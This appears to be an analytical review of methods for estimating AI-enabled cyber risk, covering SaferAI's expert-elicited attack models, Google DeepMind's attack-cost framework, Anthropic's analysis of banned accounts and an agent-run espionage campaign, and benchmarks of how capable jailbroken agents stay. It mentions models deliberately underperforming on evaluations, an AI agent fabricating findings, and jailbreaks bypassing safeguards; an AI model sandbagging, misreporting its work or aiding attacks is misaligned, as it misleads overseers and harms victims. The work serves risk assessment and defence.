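The 64% figure assumes that the two methods succeed or fail independently, and the chance is only 40% if they always succeed or fail together. SaferAI also assumes independence when a scenario has several complete paths to the goal, although it calculates shared steps only once.

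### Is the previous step enough?

SaferAI does not assume that the main steps are independent. It asks experts for the chance of each step given that the previous step succeeded and that the attacker's AI has a certain score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks:

P(attack succeeds) = P(s₁ given B) × P(s₂ given s₁ and B) × P(s₃ given s₂ and B) × …

Here s₁ means that the first step succeeds, and B is the AI's score on the benchmark assigned to the step in question. (The baseline figures take the place of B when there is no AI.)

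The full chain rule would make the third factor depend on both s₁ and s₂. Murray and colleagues argue that conditioning on the previous step is enough, because an attack that fails at any step fails altogether. This works if "the previous step succeeded" means that every step so far has succeeded, because success at step two then implies success at step one.

The formula doesn't work if a step can succeed when an earlier one has failed. Suppose half of all companies have weak defences. Steps one and three always succeed against those companies and always fail against the rest, while step two has a 50% chance of success against any company. The whole attack succeeds 25% of the time. But an expert who knows only that step two succeeded has learned nothing about the company's defences, so the expert gives step three a 50% chance and the product comes to 12.5%. The formula is right only if the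 expert remembers that an attacker who has reached step three has probably found a weak target.

This is difficult because the steps in the formula don't have to follow the order of the attack, and an attacker may use one tactic several times. For example, an attacker who has moved from one machine to a second may be able to reach a third in the same way. SaferAI asks for a single probability covering every use of the tactic, so the expert has to work out mentally how the uses are connected.

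Success at one step may also be evidence of success at the others, because a more capable AI might help with several steps at once. The experts can allow for this by conditioning their estimates for every step on the AI's benchmark score. SaferAI represents the whole calculation as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each box is an uncertain quantity and arrows show which quantities depend on which. Arrows run from the benchmark scores at the top to the attack steps, the number of attackers, the number of attempts, and the damage.

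The cyber models also contain no link between an attack's chance of success and the number of attackers, although *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that more people would probably attempt an attack that had become more likely to succeed. An expert might allow for this when estimating the number of attackers, but nothing ensures that the two estimates are consistent. For simplicity, SaferAI also left out a separate box in the network for the attacker's skill, which affects many steps.

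The methodology paper also leaves common-cause analysis to future work. In its example of a common cause, an AI's benchmark scores are too low because testers failed to bring out everything it can do, or because it deliberately underperformed. Every step that depends on those scores would then look harder for the attacker than it is, in all nine models.

### From puzzles to probabilities

Nobody has measured how often ransomware gangs succeed at each step of an attack with AIs of different abilities, so SaferAI asks experts to estimate it, using tasks from two benchmarks to indicate an AI's ability. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies paid a reward. The experts see a task, assume it is the hardest one the AI can reliably solve, and estimate the attacker's chance of completing a step with that AI's help.

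In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (March 2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues tried this on a single step, creating and deploying malicious software against a large corporation. The baseline chance of success was 25%. Seven experts estimated the chance for all five Cybench tasks, though the analysis excluded responses from two who had misunderstood the question. The estimates were 30–35% with the AI of the time and 40–65% with an AI that could solve the hardest tasks.

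The experts worked in two groups, which reached quite different conclusions. For the fourth of the five tasks, everyone who answered in the first group gave a final estimate between 55% and 60%, while both who answered in the second gave 33%. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so an AI that could solve such hard puzzles would help them greatly. The second thought that little could be learned from puzzles about real attacks, which involve many connected problems. Because the members of each group had discussed their answers, the estimates are closer to two independent opinions than to seven.

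For the December study, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part, working on the model of ransomware attacks on smaller companies. Each expert answered alone, joined an online discussion run by experienced forecasters, and then answered again. The model has ten quantities to estimate at five levels of AI ability, so each round required 50 best guesses. With each guess, the expert also gave a lowest and highest plausible value, a level of confidence in that range, and reasons.

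Many of the experts struggled to say what an AI's skill at hacking puzzles implied about its ability to negotiate a ransom. One gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability. The experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers, which, unlike probabilities, have no natural upper limit.

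Murray and colleagues combine the experts' answers using Monte Carlo simulation, running the calculation many times with values drawn from the experts' ranges. Each run uses only one expert's answers, because someone who expects AI to help a lot with one step may expect it to help with the others too, and mixing answers from different people would hide this.

### Simulated experts

One model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work, so SaferAI used simulated experts for the other eight. It prompted Anthropic's AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five specialists, such as a malware analyst and a researcher in AI security. A human expert then checked all the answers for implausible values.

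Both human and simulated experts worked on the ransomware model, so their estimates can be compared. The simulated experts' estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, so if all three were 70% lower, the estimated risk would be 97% lower. The human experts did in fact expect a much larger increase in risk than the simulated ones, in places more than ten times as large.

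We don't know whether the human experts' estimates were accurate. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts resembled the more conservative human ones, and they warn that the simulated results may systematically understate the total risk. The simulated experts also sometimes expected less help from an AI that could solve a harder task, which was illogical because the instructions said that it could solve all the easier ones too.

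The five simulated specialists disagreed with one another less than the nine humans did. Their agreement is weak evidence that they were right, since all five were the same AI model with different instructions. A second round didn't improve their answers much, whereas human experts usually do better after discussion.

### What "current AI" meant

SaferAI compared the baseline with an AI that can solve nearly all the benchmark tasks, and with one that represents the best AI available when it ran its final simulations in October 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted, and the best known result on BountyBench was 12.5%, from an OpenAI coding agent. SaferAI noted that the BountyBench results didn't include newer models, so 12.5% was probably too low even then.

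AI in late 2026 is much more capable than either score indicates. The estimates for an AI that solves nearly everything may now fit current AI better than those labelled state of the art.

SaferAI's way of turning a benchmark score into a level of ability is also awkward. The OpenAI agent had found five of the flaws in BountyBench, which SaferAI ranks 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47 from easiest to hardest. Those ranks add up to 113. Adding the ranks from the easiest task upwards gives 105 after 14 tasks and 120 after 15, so SaferAI treats the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. The agent had failed at 12 of those 14 and solved three much harder ones.

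The human experts had seen only five of the tasks, so SaferAI looked for the hardest of these within the first 14. It appears to have picked the wrong one, because the chosen task is ranked 13th in the text but 16th in the list of selected tasks. The only one of the five within the first 14 is ranked 3rd. By SaferAI's own rule, the human estimates for "current AI" assumed too capable an AI.

### Seven increases and two decreases

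The nine scenarios cover attackers from OC1 to OC5 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, where OC1 is an amateur and OC5 is a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. The last column shows how the AI of late 2025 changes expected damage relative to the baseline.

| Attacker | Attack | Change |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: one amateur | Invoice fraud against smaller organisations | Increase, the largest of the nine |
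| OC2: one to three people | Data theft and extortion | Increase |
| OC2: one to three people | Stealing and selling access to companies | Increase |
| OC3: about ten professionals | Flooding a company's online services with traffic | Increase |
| OC3: about ten professionals | Ransomware against a smaller company | Increase |
| OC3: about ten professionals | Ransomware against a large company | Decrease |
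| OC4: a leading cyber-capable institution | Sabotage of a smaller power utility | Increase |
| OC4: a leading cyber-capable institution | Sabotage of a large power utility | Increase |
| OC5: a top state unit | Espionage against a defence contractor | Decrease |

SaferAI chose only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the increases in seven of the nine don't show what share of all cyberattacks AI makes worse. This selection also makes the two decreases more surprising.

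Murray and colleagues offer two explanations for them. The first is that the simulated experts thought the AI of the time would hinder skilled attackers and sometimes mislead them. That may be true of someone trying out a new tool, but an attacker who finds that AI hinders them can stop using it, so this effect shouldn't reduce the risk for long.

The second explanation is about how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. Some baseline ranges were very lopsided, with a small chance of extreme values, and the simulated experts often replaced them with narrower, more even ranges. This can lower the average even when the most likely value goes up. For quantities such as damage, SaferAI uses a distribution with this average:

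average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

In an invented example, the baseline damage from an attack ranges from 0 to $100 million, with a most likely value of $10 million and an average of $23 million. For the same attack with AI assistance, a simulated expert raises the most likely value to $12 million but narrows the range to between $5 million and $25 million. The average falls to $13 million, so AI appears to make the attack less harmful, even though the expert's estimate of the damage from a typical attack rose.

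The same thing happened to individual quantities in some of the seven scenarios where the total rose, so those increases may be too small. The estimated risks are significantly higher even than these with an AI that can solve nearly all the benchmark tasks.

The part of the formula that accounts for most of the increase varies by scenario. In some it is the chance of success, and in others it is the number of attackers or the damage, but it is never the number of attempts. SaferAI paired small and large targets partly to find out whether AI helps ransomware groups move on to larger companies, and the models give no clear sign that it does.

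Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but they think the results can still help with relative judgements, such as which risks to deal with first. However, if the simulated experts narrowed the ranges more in one scenario than in another, the ranking of the scenarios could also be wrong.

### Safeguards, defenders and partial success

The models assume that attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous abilities, because they have either jailbroken it or obtained a modified copy of a model that anyone can download. They therefore cover only uplift, one of the three things a developer might test. They don't measure how well safeguards work, and they don't include action controls on an agent.

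SaferAI made this choice deliberately. In the March pilot, Murray and colleagues split the chance of success into the chance of getting access to the AI and the chance of succeeding with that access, and asked only about the second. The December report suggests also multiplying by the chance of access later, as safeguards improve.

That number should multiply only the added risk, since attackers can still attack without the AI, as in the UK example. Suppose AI would raise the ransomware risk from $102 million to $200 million, and that half of all attackers get access. The risk is then $151 million. Multiplying the whole $200 million by one half would give $100 million, which is less than the risk with no AI. A single number would also leave out the delays measured in the UK example.

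The models leave out how defenders might respond, such as by using AI to find flaws in their own systems or by spending more on security as losses grow. Murray and colleagues justify this by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. The argument is more convincing for estimating next year's risk than for forecasting the risk from much more capable AI, which defenders would have had time to prepare for.

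Each step in the models also either succeeds or fails, and one failure ends the attack, but real attacks can partly succeed. The ransomware model requires the attackers to steal the victim's files and lock them, so a group that only steals them counts as having failed. Yet the report notes that Cl0p, a well-known ransomware group, increasingly steals data without locking anything, and the total leaves out the damage from such attacks. An attacker might also complete a step but leave traces that make a later step harder, and recording the step only as a success or failure misses this.

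### Would it be better to ask for the answer directly?

When SaferAI presented the work on an online forum, a commenter questioned whether splitting up the problem helps at all. The commenter suggested describing a new AI model to cybersecurity experts and asking how much damage they expect it to cause in a year. The experts could consider anything they think important, such as attacks multiplying once they become profitable, or companies improving their defences after heavy losses. A fixed formula leaves out such effects unless someone has built them in.

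SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more readily. Two people may answer a broad question differently because they are imagining different attacks, and nobody would notice. Splitting up the problem also shows where the risk comes from, which matters to anyone deciding what to defend. SaferAI cited older research in which estimating the parts gave better results than estimating the whole, but conceded that this might not apply to its own models. It also acknowledged that combining the estimates could lose any accuracy gained by asking narrow questions.

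The commenter wasn't persuaded that agreement was an advantage. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree with the formula, and using only their answers about the steps hides that disagreement.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes much of this problem. Splitting a step into specific methods makes each estimate easier, but it leaves out methods that nobody listed, which an expert judging the whole step might have allowed for. Experts may also imagine different circumstances for different parts, so that the combined estimate describes no attack that could happen. SaferAI therefore stops splitting a step when splitting it further would introduce more error than it removes.

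The commenter has the better argument about accuracy, at least until someone compares the two methods. SaferAI said it would like to use both and check one against the other, but had lacked the time and money. Its models are more useful than a single total for finding out why people disagree, because a reader who thinks $102 million is wrong can say which input should change: the ten groups, the 200 attempts or the 60% chance of getting into the network.

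Agreement between two methods still wouldn't prove that either was right. The methodology paper proposes publishing predictions before experiments that compare attackers with and without AI. It also predicts that once AI can solve nearly all of BountyBench, the number of attacks per group that combine data theft with file locking should rise enough for companies that track cybercrime to notice. But it would be hard to tell how much of the rise was due to AI, because criminals' habits and AI models are both changing quickly.

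## Google DeepMind and Anthropic: which attack stages matter most

SaferAI's models are based on experts' estimates of how AI would affect each step of an attack. Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which both develop advanced AI, have records of how attackers try to use it. Google DeepMind used such records to choose typical attacks, identified which stages take attackers the most resources, and tested a model on the skills those stages require. Anthropic used MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue that SaferAI also used, to sort the activity of accounts it had banned.

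### The stages that cost the most

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (March 2025) that the main danger from AI in cybersecurity is that it could make the expensive stages of an attack cheap. Finding an unknown flaw in software, for example, can take specialists months, which puts it out of reach of most criminals. The framework tracks the cost of a basket of typical attacks, which Rodriguez and colleagues compare to the way economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of typical goods.

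To choose a basket of attacks, the researchers drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, recorded by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, and on the group's wider records of cyber incidents. They chose seven kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and flooding a service with traffic. They then divided attacks into the seven stages of a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin and looked for bottlenecks, the stages attackers find hardest to get past.

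To check their choice of bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive security experts, who attack systems to test them, to estimate the cost of repeating 13 very damaging attacks from 2010 onwards. Each expert took two attacks and estimated, for every stage, how many days a Google security expert of median skill would need without AI and how much money that person would have to spend on things like equipment. Seven attacks received estimates from two experts each, and the other six received an estimate from one expert and anonymous comments from a second. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

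| Stage | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance: studying the target | 7 | 19% | $44,800 |
| Weaponization: preparing the tools | 9 | 36% | $206,700 |
| Delivery: getting them to the target | 4 | 8% | $15,800 |
| Exploitation: using a weakness to get in | 4 | 10% | $19,300 |
| Installation: securing a lasting foothold | 2 | 3% | $8,300 |
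| Command and control: staying in contact | 3 | 6% | $17,300 |
| Actions on objectives: stealing or destroying | 5 | 18% | $525,000 |

The last row depends heavily on one attack, the 2020 compromise of the software company SolarWinds. Without it, the average cost of the final stage falls from $525,000 to $16,500, and its share falls to 11%.

Costs add up at an AND gate, as in Schneier's safe. If AI made weaponization free, an attack with the average split of costs between stages would still cost 64% as much as before, so AI would have to help with several stages to reduce the total drastically. Probabilities multiply instead, as in SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks*, so raising one tactic's chance of success from 50% to 100% doubles the chance that the whole attack succeeds, however little that tactic costs.

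The cost study could therefore miss stages that are cheap but usually fail. All 13 attacks made the list because they did enough damage or came close, and the experts estimated what it would take to repeat them. If a stage costs $5,000 per attempt and works one time in ten, an attacker would spend $50,000 on it on average, but someone who estimated the cost of only the successful attempt would put down $5,000. The study also assumes a skilled attacker. A novice might be unable to prepare the tools at any price, and removing that obstacle could matter more than the 36% suggests.

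Evidence from real attacks can also show where a bottleneck lies. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, note that one industry group recorded a sudden drop in phishing attacks in 2023 and attributed it to the closure of a free service for registering website names. The FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing in the year after ChatGPT's release. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails probably wasn't the bottleneck, although they acknowledge that attackers may have been slow to adopt AI. Rodriguez and colleagues, by contrast, count preparing the message or attachment as a phishing bottleneck, and they expect AI to help by making emails more convincing.

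### Passing the stages but failing the attack

Rodriguez and colleagues tested the skills needed at the bottlenecks with 50 unpublished challenges from an outside company, Pattern Labs. In each challenge, the model had to find a hidden piece of text, using up to 30 commands per attempt. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an experimental model in early 2025, solved 11 or 12 of the 50. The paper gives both totals, one counting none of the 12 hardest challenges as solved and the other counting one. The model succeeded in 40% of attempts at challenges about evading detection, 30% at malware development, 11% at gathering information and 6% at exploiting weaknesses. The researchers concluded that it could neither carry out a whole attack nor help much with a high-impact one. They also noted that most existing tests concentrated on exploitation and neglected evasion, where this model did best.

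That result was soon out of date. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reported that by July 2025 Google's newer model had solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges. In November, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reported that the next model had solved 11 of the 12, including two where it found an unintended shortcut.

Each of these challenges covers one bottleneck. Google DeepMind had expected them to become too easy for models, so it had also commissioned 13 harder, more realistic end-to-end challenges. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them. That result is from late 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, but the gap between the scores on the two sets is important for anyone who tests stages separately.

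Part of the gap could come from Google DeepMind's scoring, which counts a challenge as solved if at least one of 10 to 200 attempts succeeds. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of getting through each of four stages. Given 200 attempts at each stage separately, it will almost certainly solve all four. But its chance of getting through all four in a single run is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000, and even 200 full runs would give it only about one chance in 800. An agent that can retry a failed stage during a run would do better than this. Counting a challenge as solved after one success is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but the result can't be used as a probability in an attack tree.

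The 13 new challenges were also harder in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the difficulty of joining stages. None of these scores directly measures how much money or time AI saves an attacker, which is what the framework is meant to track. Google DeepMind's experts interpret the scores using estimates of how much of each stage AI could automate.

### What 832 banned accounts used AI for

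Anthropic's evidence comes from use of its own model, Claude. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They wrote a summary of each account's activity and matched it to techniques in ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observed actions, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

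The results fit the cost study fairly well. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop tools and other capabilities for an attack, which is roughly the work that Google's experts found most expensive. Defence evasion, the tactic of avoiding detection, appeared in 84% of accounts. The cost study couldn't give evasion its own share because Lockheed Martin's seven stages don't list it separately, but its frequency supports the complaint by Rodriguez and colleagues that tests neglect it.

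Privilege escalation, lateral movement, exfiltration and impact, which take place deep inside a victim's network, together made up only 8.7% of the actions. AI's help may still matter as much at those stages, because a count of requests doesn't measure uplift. People may ask a model to write malware because that part of an attack takes the most resources, because the model is good at it, or because they can do it without time pressure before an attack starts. The count doesn't show which reason applies.

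Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement (reaching other machines), but they averaged 56.4 on Anthropic's risk score, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with the score (0.27). Anthropic's grading of technical skill had a similarly weak correlation with the rest of the score (0.28).

### Why Anthropic adds instead of multiplying

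The risk score runs from 0 to 100 and is the sum of three parts, as Guru and colleagues explain:

- **Threat profile, up to 35 points.** This covers how clear the person's malicious intent is, how skilled they appear, what threat intelligence suggests about them, and how they try to avoid detection.
- **The model's contribution, up to 35 points.** This covers how far the model could enable the harm, and how easily the person could automate actions through the interface they used.
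- **Impact, up to 30 points.** This covers the actual or potential consequences of AI's involvement, as judged by automated classifiers and human investigators.

Standard risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact. This makes sense for predicting harm, because harm requires someone who wants to carry out an attack, a way to do it and a target it would damage. If any of these is missing, the product is zero.

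Guru and colleagues want to know which accounts deserve attention, and a product of zero can be misleading. In one of their examples, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces a tool that could spread from machine to machine. The product is zero because the user has no harmful intent, but Anthropic would still want to know that its model had helped make the tool. In another, someone with obvious malicious intent uses Claude to write working malware, and investigators have found no victim yet. Multiplication would again give zero, even though this is when Anthropic would most like to step in.

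Suppose, with invented scores, that the accidental toolmaker gets 0 for threat, 33 for the model's contribution and 27 for potential impact, while a second person gets 18, 18 and 15. Adding the scores puts the toolmaker first, with 60 against 51. If we instead multiply the scores as fractions of their maximums, the second person comes first, with about 0.13 against zero. Adding may well be more useful for deciding which safeguard to improve, but multiplying is probably better for predicting the next break-in.

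The malware example is a weaker argument against multiplication than it looks, because finding no victim doesn't mean there will never be one. An analyst estimating probabilities would put the chance that the person will use the malware above zero, so the product would also be above zero. The problem comes from treating missing evidence as a zero, an easy mistake when the inputs are whatever investigators happen to have seen. The accidental toolmaker is a better argument for addition, because someone else could use the tool to cause harm, whatever its maker intended.

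Anthropic openly accepts that, because the score is a sum, it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. An account that scores 80 isn't necessarily twice as likely to cause harm as one that scores 40, and adding up all the scores wouldn't give the expected damage.

### Ordinary steps joined together

The account that scored the full 100 belonged to an operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and investigators confirmed a handful of intrusions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved important decisions, such as when to move from studying a network to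 breaking into it. In one sequence, the agent worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

This operation looks unremarkable if we count its steps. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. The median account used 16 techniques, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) describes the operation's 30 techniques as comparable to those of many medium-risk actors. The group also used mostly ordinary tools, and much of its own development work went into connecting them to the agent. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which used 11 months of Anthropic's data, similarly found that fewer than 2.5% of AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques, according to TechTarget.

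Guru and colleagues think this group stood out because it had an agent chain the steps together, deciding what to do next as it learned more about each network. ATT&CK has no entry for this kind of coordination, and attack trees tend to leave it out. Schneier's AND gate adds up the costs of the branches below it but includes no cost for coordinating them, which was a reasonable simplification when the same people carried out every step. If an agent can take over the coordination, an attack may become much cheaper even though no single step does.

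A test that scores each stage alone would therefore miss the feature that Anthropic considers most important. It wouldn't show whether the model can use what it learned at one stage in the next, or change its plan when something fails. It could also make the model look more capable than it is. Anthropic reports that during the espionage campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have working passwords when it didn't. In a challenge with a flag, the tester knows immediately whether the model has succeeded, but in a real attack, a false report of success can misdirect the later stages unless someone checks it, as the operators of this campaign had to.

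Safeguards can have the same weakness. Each task given to Claude looked legitimate on its own, and Anthropic detected the campaign because of its sustained activity. A safeguard test made up of single requests might have produced a good result but missed the attack.

The campaign became public in the same month that Google DeepMind reported a score of zero out of 13 on its end-to-end challenges. The two results are compatible because they come from different models, human operators approved Claude's progress, and the attackers had built their own software around the model. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had warned in January 2025 that the software used in a test is only one of the setups an attacker might use, and that attackers might develop better ones. A low score on an end-to-end test could therefore simply mean that the testers built a worse agent than an attacker would.

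One campaign can't establish that chaining matters more than everything else. The score of 100 is weak evidence for it, since a state-sponsored group that broke into government agencies would get many points for threat and impact even if people had done all the work. The account of how the campaign ran is better evidence, and later cases suggest the campaign wasn't an isolated case. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic reports that the same way of operating has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals, and that publicly available software now reproduces much of what the 2025 group had to build.

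### Only the attackers who were caught

The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of its study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues mostly interpret this rise as a change in attackers, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

Better detection could in principle explain the whole increase. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of all malicious users were medium risk or higher throughout the year, and that Anthropic always caught 10% of the low-risk ones. If it caught 5% of the higher-risk users in the first half of the year and 13% in the second, their share of banned accounts would rise from 33% to 57% without any change in the attackers. Guru and colleagues have some evidence of a real change, because activity inside victims' networks became more common while the development of new tools became less common.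 But this evidence comes from the same banned accounts, and better detection of serious attackers could also produce that pattern.

The 832 accounts are also only a subset of those Anthropic banned. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to identify the techniques, which probably favours people who used Claude heavily. The sample excludes attackers who avoided detection, used another company's model or ran one on their own computers. Someone who prepares an attack with Claude and then switches to a different model once inside the network would appear to have stopped at preparation. This is another reason not to conclude from the small share of late-stage activity that attackers make little use of AI in the late stages.

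Google DeepMind's evidence is selective in other ways. Rodriguez and colleagues relied on AI misuse by known, mostly sophisticated hacking groups to decide which attacks were likely, and the cost study covered only exceptionally serious attacks. Both choices suit a company worried about severe harm, but they show little about what AI does for ordinary criminals.

Anthropic's next set of accounts may be harder to compare with this one because the company has used the study's results to update its detection systems. They now look for the kinds of activity associated with high scores. If they work, they will catch more high-scoring accounts, and the share rated medium risk or higher could rise again even if attackers don't change their behavior.

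## Tests of whether jailbroken models stay capable

A developer might estimate how often an attacker would succeed by multiplying the rate at which jailbreaks get past its safeguards by the model's success rate without safeguards. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) contains numbers of roughly this kind. The model had a violation rate of 30% on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents, and solved 53% of the Cybench hacking puzzles in a test of its abilities before safeguards. Multiplying these gives 16%, which xAI doesn't calculate and which wouldn't mean much, because the two sets of tasks are different and the AgentHarm test used no jailbreaks.

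Running both tests on the same tasks would help, but the second number must also measure the model's capability once the safeguard has been bypassed. This can differ from the unrestricted model's score because the jailbreak may make the model worse at the task, and because the requests that get through may be easier or harder than the ones the model refuses.

### Scoring refusal and failure separately

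*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) has 110 harmful tasks in 11 categories, such as fraud, harassment and cybercrime, with variations in wording that bring the total to 440. Each task requires an agent to use two to eight simulated tools, usually in a particular order. In one fraud task, the agent has to find a seller of forged passports and email an order. The agent earns partial credit for passing some of the checks, such as using the right tools and writing to the right address. Another AI model grades only narrow points, such as whether the agent asked for the right thing in the email.

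A separate judge checks all of the agent's messages for refusals, because an agent may use several tools before it refuses. Each task also has a harmless counterpart, such as emailing a consulate about a lost passport. These counterparts give an idea of how well the agent does similar work when it has no reason to refuse.

These scores let us check the multiplication. The table uses results for five models from 2024, all attacked with the same jailbreak.

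| Model | Harmful tasks not refused | Score on harmless tasks | Product | Actual score on harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.3% | 82.0% | 68% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 89.9% | 78% | 72.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 97.7% | 79.9% | 78% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.5% | 64.6% | 62% | 56.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 58.3% | 66.8% | 39% | 45.7% |

The product is almost exactly right for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, somewhat too high for three models and too low for Claude 3 Opus. Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that jailbroken agents largely keep their capabilities, which seems fair for this jailbreak and these tasks.

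The scores are easy to misread as compliance rates. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes GPT-4o's jailbroken score of 73% that way. But the model refused only 13.6% of the tasks, so much of the gap between its score and 100% came from tasks it attempted but didn't fully complete.

A model's average score on the tasks it didn't refuse can also depend heavily on which tasks those were. Without a jailbreak, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 91.0% on the tasks it didn't refuse in the public test set, but only 37.4% in a private set that the researchers held back. It refused most tasks in both sets, so each average covered fewer than 40 tasks. With the jailbreak, it refused far fewer, and the two averages were nearly equal, at 81.9% and 80.7%.

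A jailbreak rate from a chatbot test may not apply to an agent. Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote 76 of their agent tasks as requests that a chatbot could answer without tools. When jailbroken, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 72.7% of the chat requests but only 29.5% of the agent tasks. A developer who combined the chat refusal rate with an agent's capability score would greatly underestimate the risk.

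### The same tasks on newer models

In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) ran 176 of the AgentHarm tasks on newer models, with and without a simple jailbreak. DeepSeek 3.2 refused 47.7% of the harmful tasks without the jailbreak and none with it, and its score on them rose from 38.9% to 85.3%. No model averaged more than about 83% on the harmless versions, so the jailbreak doesn't seem to have made DeepSeek less capable.

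The jailbreak also cut Gemini 3 Pro's refusals from 61.9% of tasks to 44.9%, but its score stayed at about 23%, so the model attempted more tasks without doing more harm overall. If refused tasks earned nothing, its average on the tasks it attempted fell from 61% to 41%.

Multiplication gave the least accurate estimate for GPT 5.2 without a jailbreak. The model refused 48.9% of the harmful tasks, and its results on harmless tasks suggest that it completes about 70% of the work when it doesn't refuse. Multiplying the share of tasks it didn't refuse by 70% predicts a score of 36%, but its actual score was 10.1%. It may have made only a partial attempt at some tasks, or declined in ways the judge didn't recognise as refusals. Either way, the share of tasks a model doesn't refuse is a poor measure of how often its safeguards fail.

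Agents can also score low on harm because they get stuck. In *SEAM* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, GPT-6.1-sol almost never took the harmful action at high reasoning effort. But it ran out of steps in 94.7% of the runs used to measure harm, mostly because it kept returning to the same pages. An attacker with a better setup might get it to finish.

### The jailbreak tax

AgentHarm tested how well agents completed tasks after one main jailbreak. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared eight jailbreaks and found that some made models much less capable, a loss it calls the jailbreak tax.

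The researchers wanted to avoid grading harmful answers, since most human graders and AI judges lack the expertise to judge whether instructions for a weapon would work. They also needed an unrestricted version of the same model for comparison, which outside researchers rarely have. So they made models treat harmless questions with known answers as forbidden. The questions covered school mathematics, competition mathematics and multiple-choice biosecurity. For Meta's LLaMA 3.1 models, they added an instruction to refuse the topic or trained the model to refuse it. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded mathematics problems to be about things like bombs, which triggered its existing safeguards.

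The tax is the share of the original accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

Tax = (accuracy of unrestricted model − accuracy of jailbroken answers) / accuracy of unrestricted model

The second accuracy counts only questions where the jailbreak got an answer, so it is the conditional number that the multiplication needs.

The losses in accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92%. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model, for example, normally solves 93.9% of the school mathematics problems, but it would solve about 8% under a jailbreak that reduces its accuracy by 91%. If that jailbreak got an answer half the time, multiplying that rate by the model's normal score would predict success on 47% of problems, but the true figure would be about 4%.

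Some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy on the same model, which shows that the refusal training and instructions hadn't damaged its abilities. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, two jailbreaks got an answer more than 99% of the time, while accuracy fell by up to 26%. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced accuracy. Neither harder problems nor smaller models consistently led to a larger loss.

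The percentages for mathematics and biosecurity aren't directly comparable, because the biosecurity questions have four options and guessing gets about a quarter of them right. The same LLaMA model normally scores 79.2% on them. If a jailbreak wiped out all its knowledge and it guessed, its accuracy would fall to 25%, which counts as a loss of only 68%.

Wrong answers from jailbroken models can look convincing. One model gave detailed reasoning but answered 7 kilograms when the correct answer was 20. A test that counts such answers as successful jailbreaks overstates the danger. The loss of accuracy would hinder novices most, because they can't tell which answers are wrong.

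### Stronger models lose less

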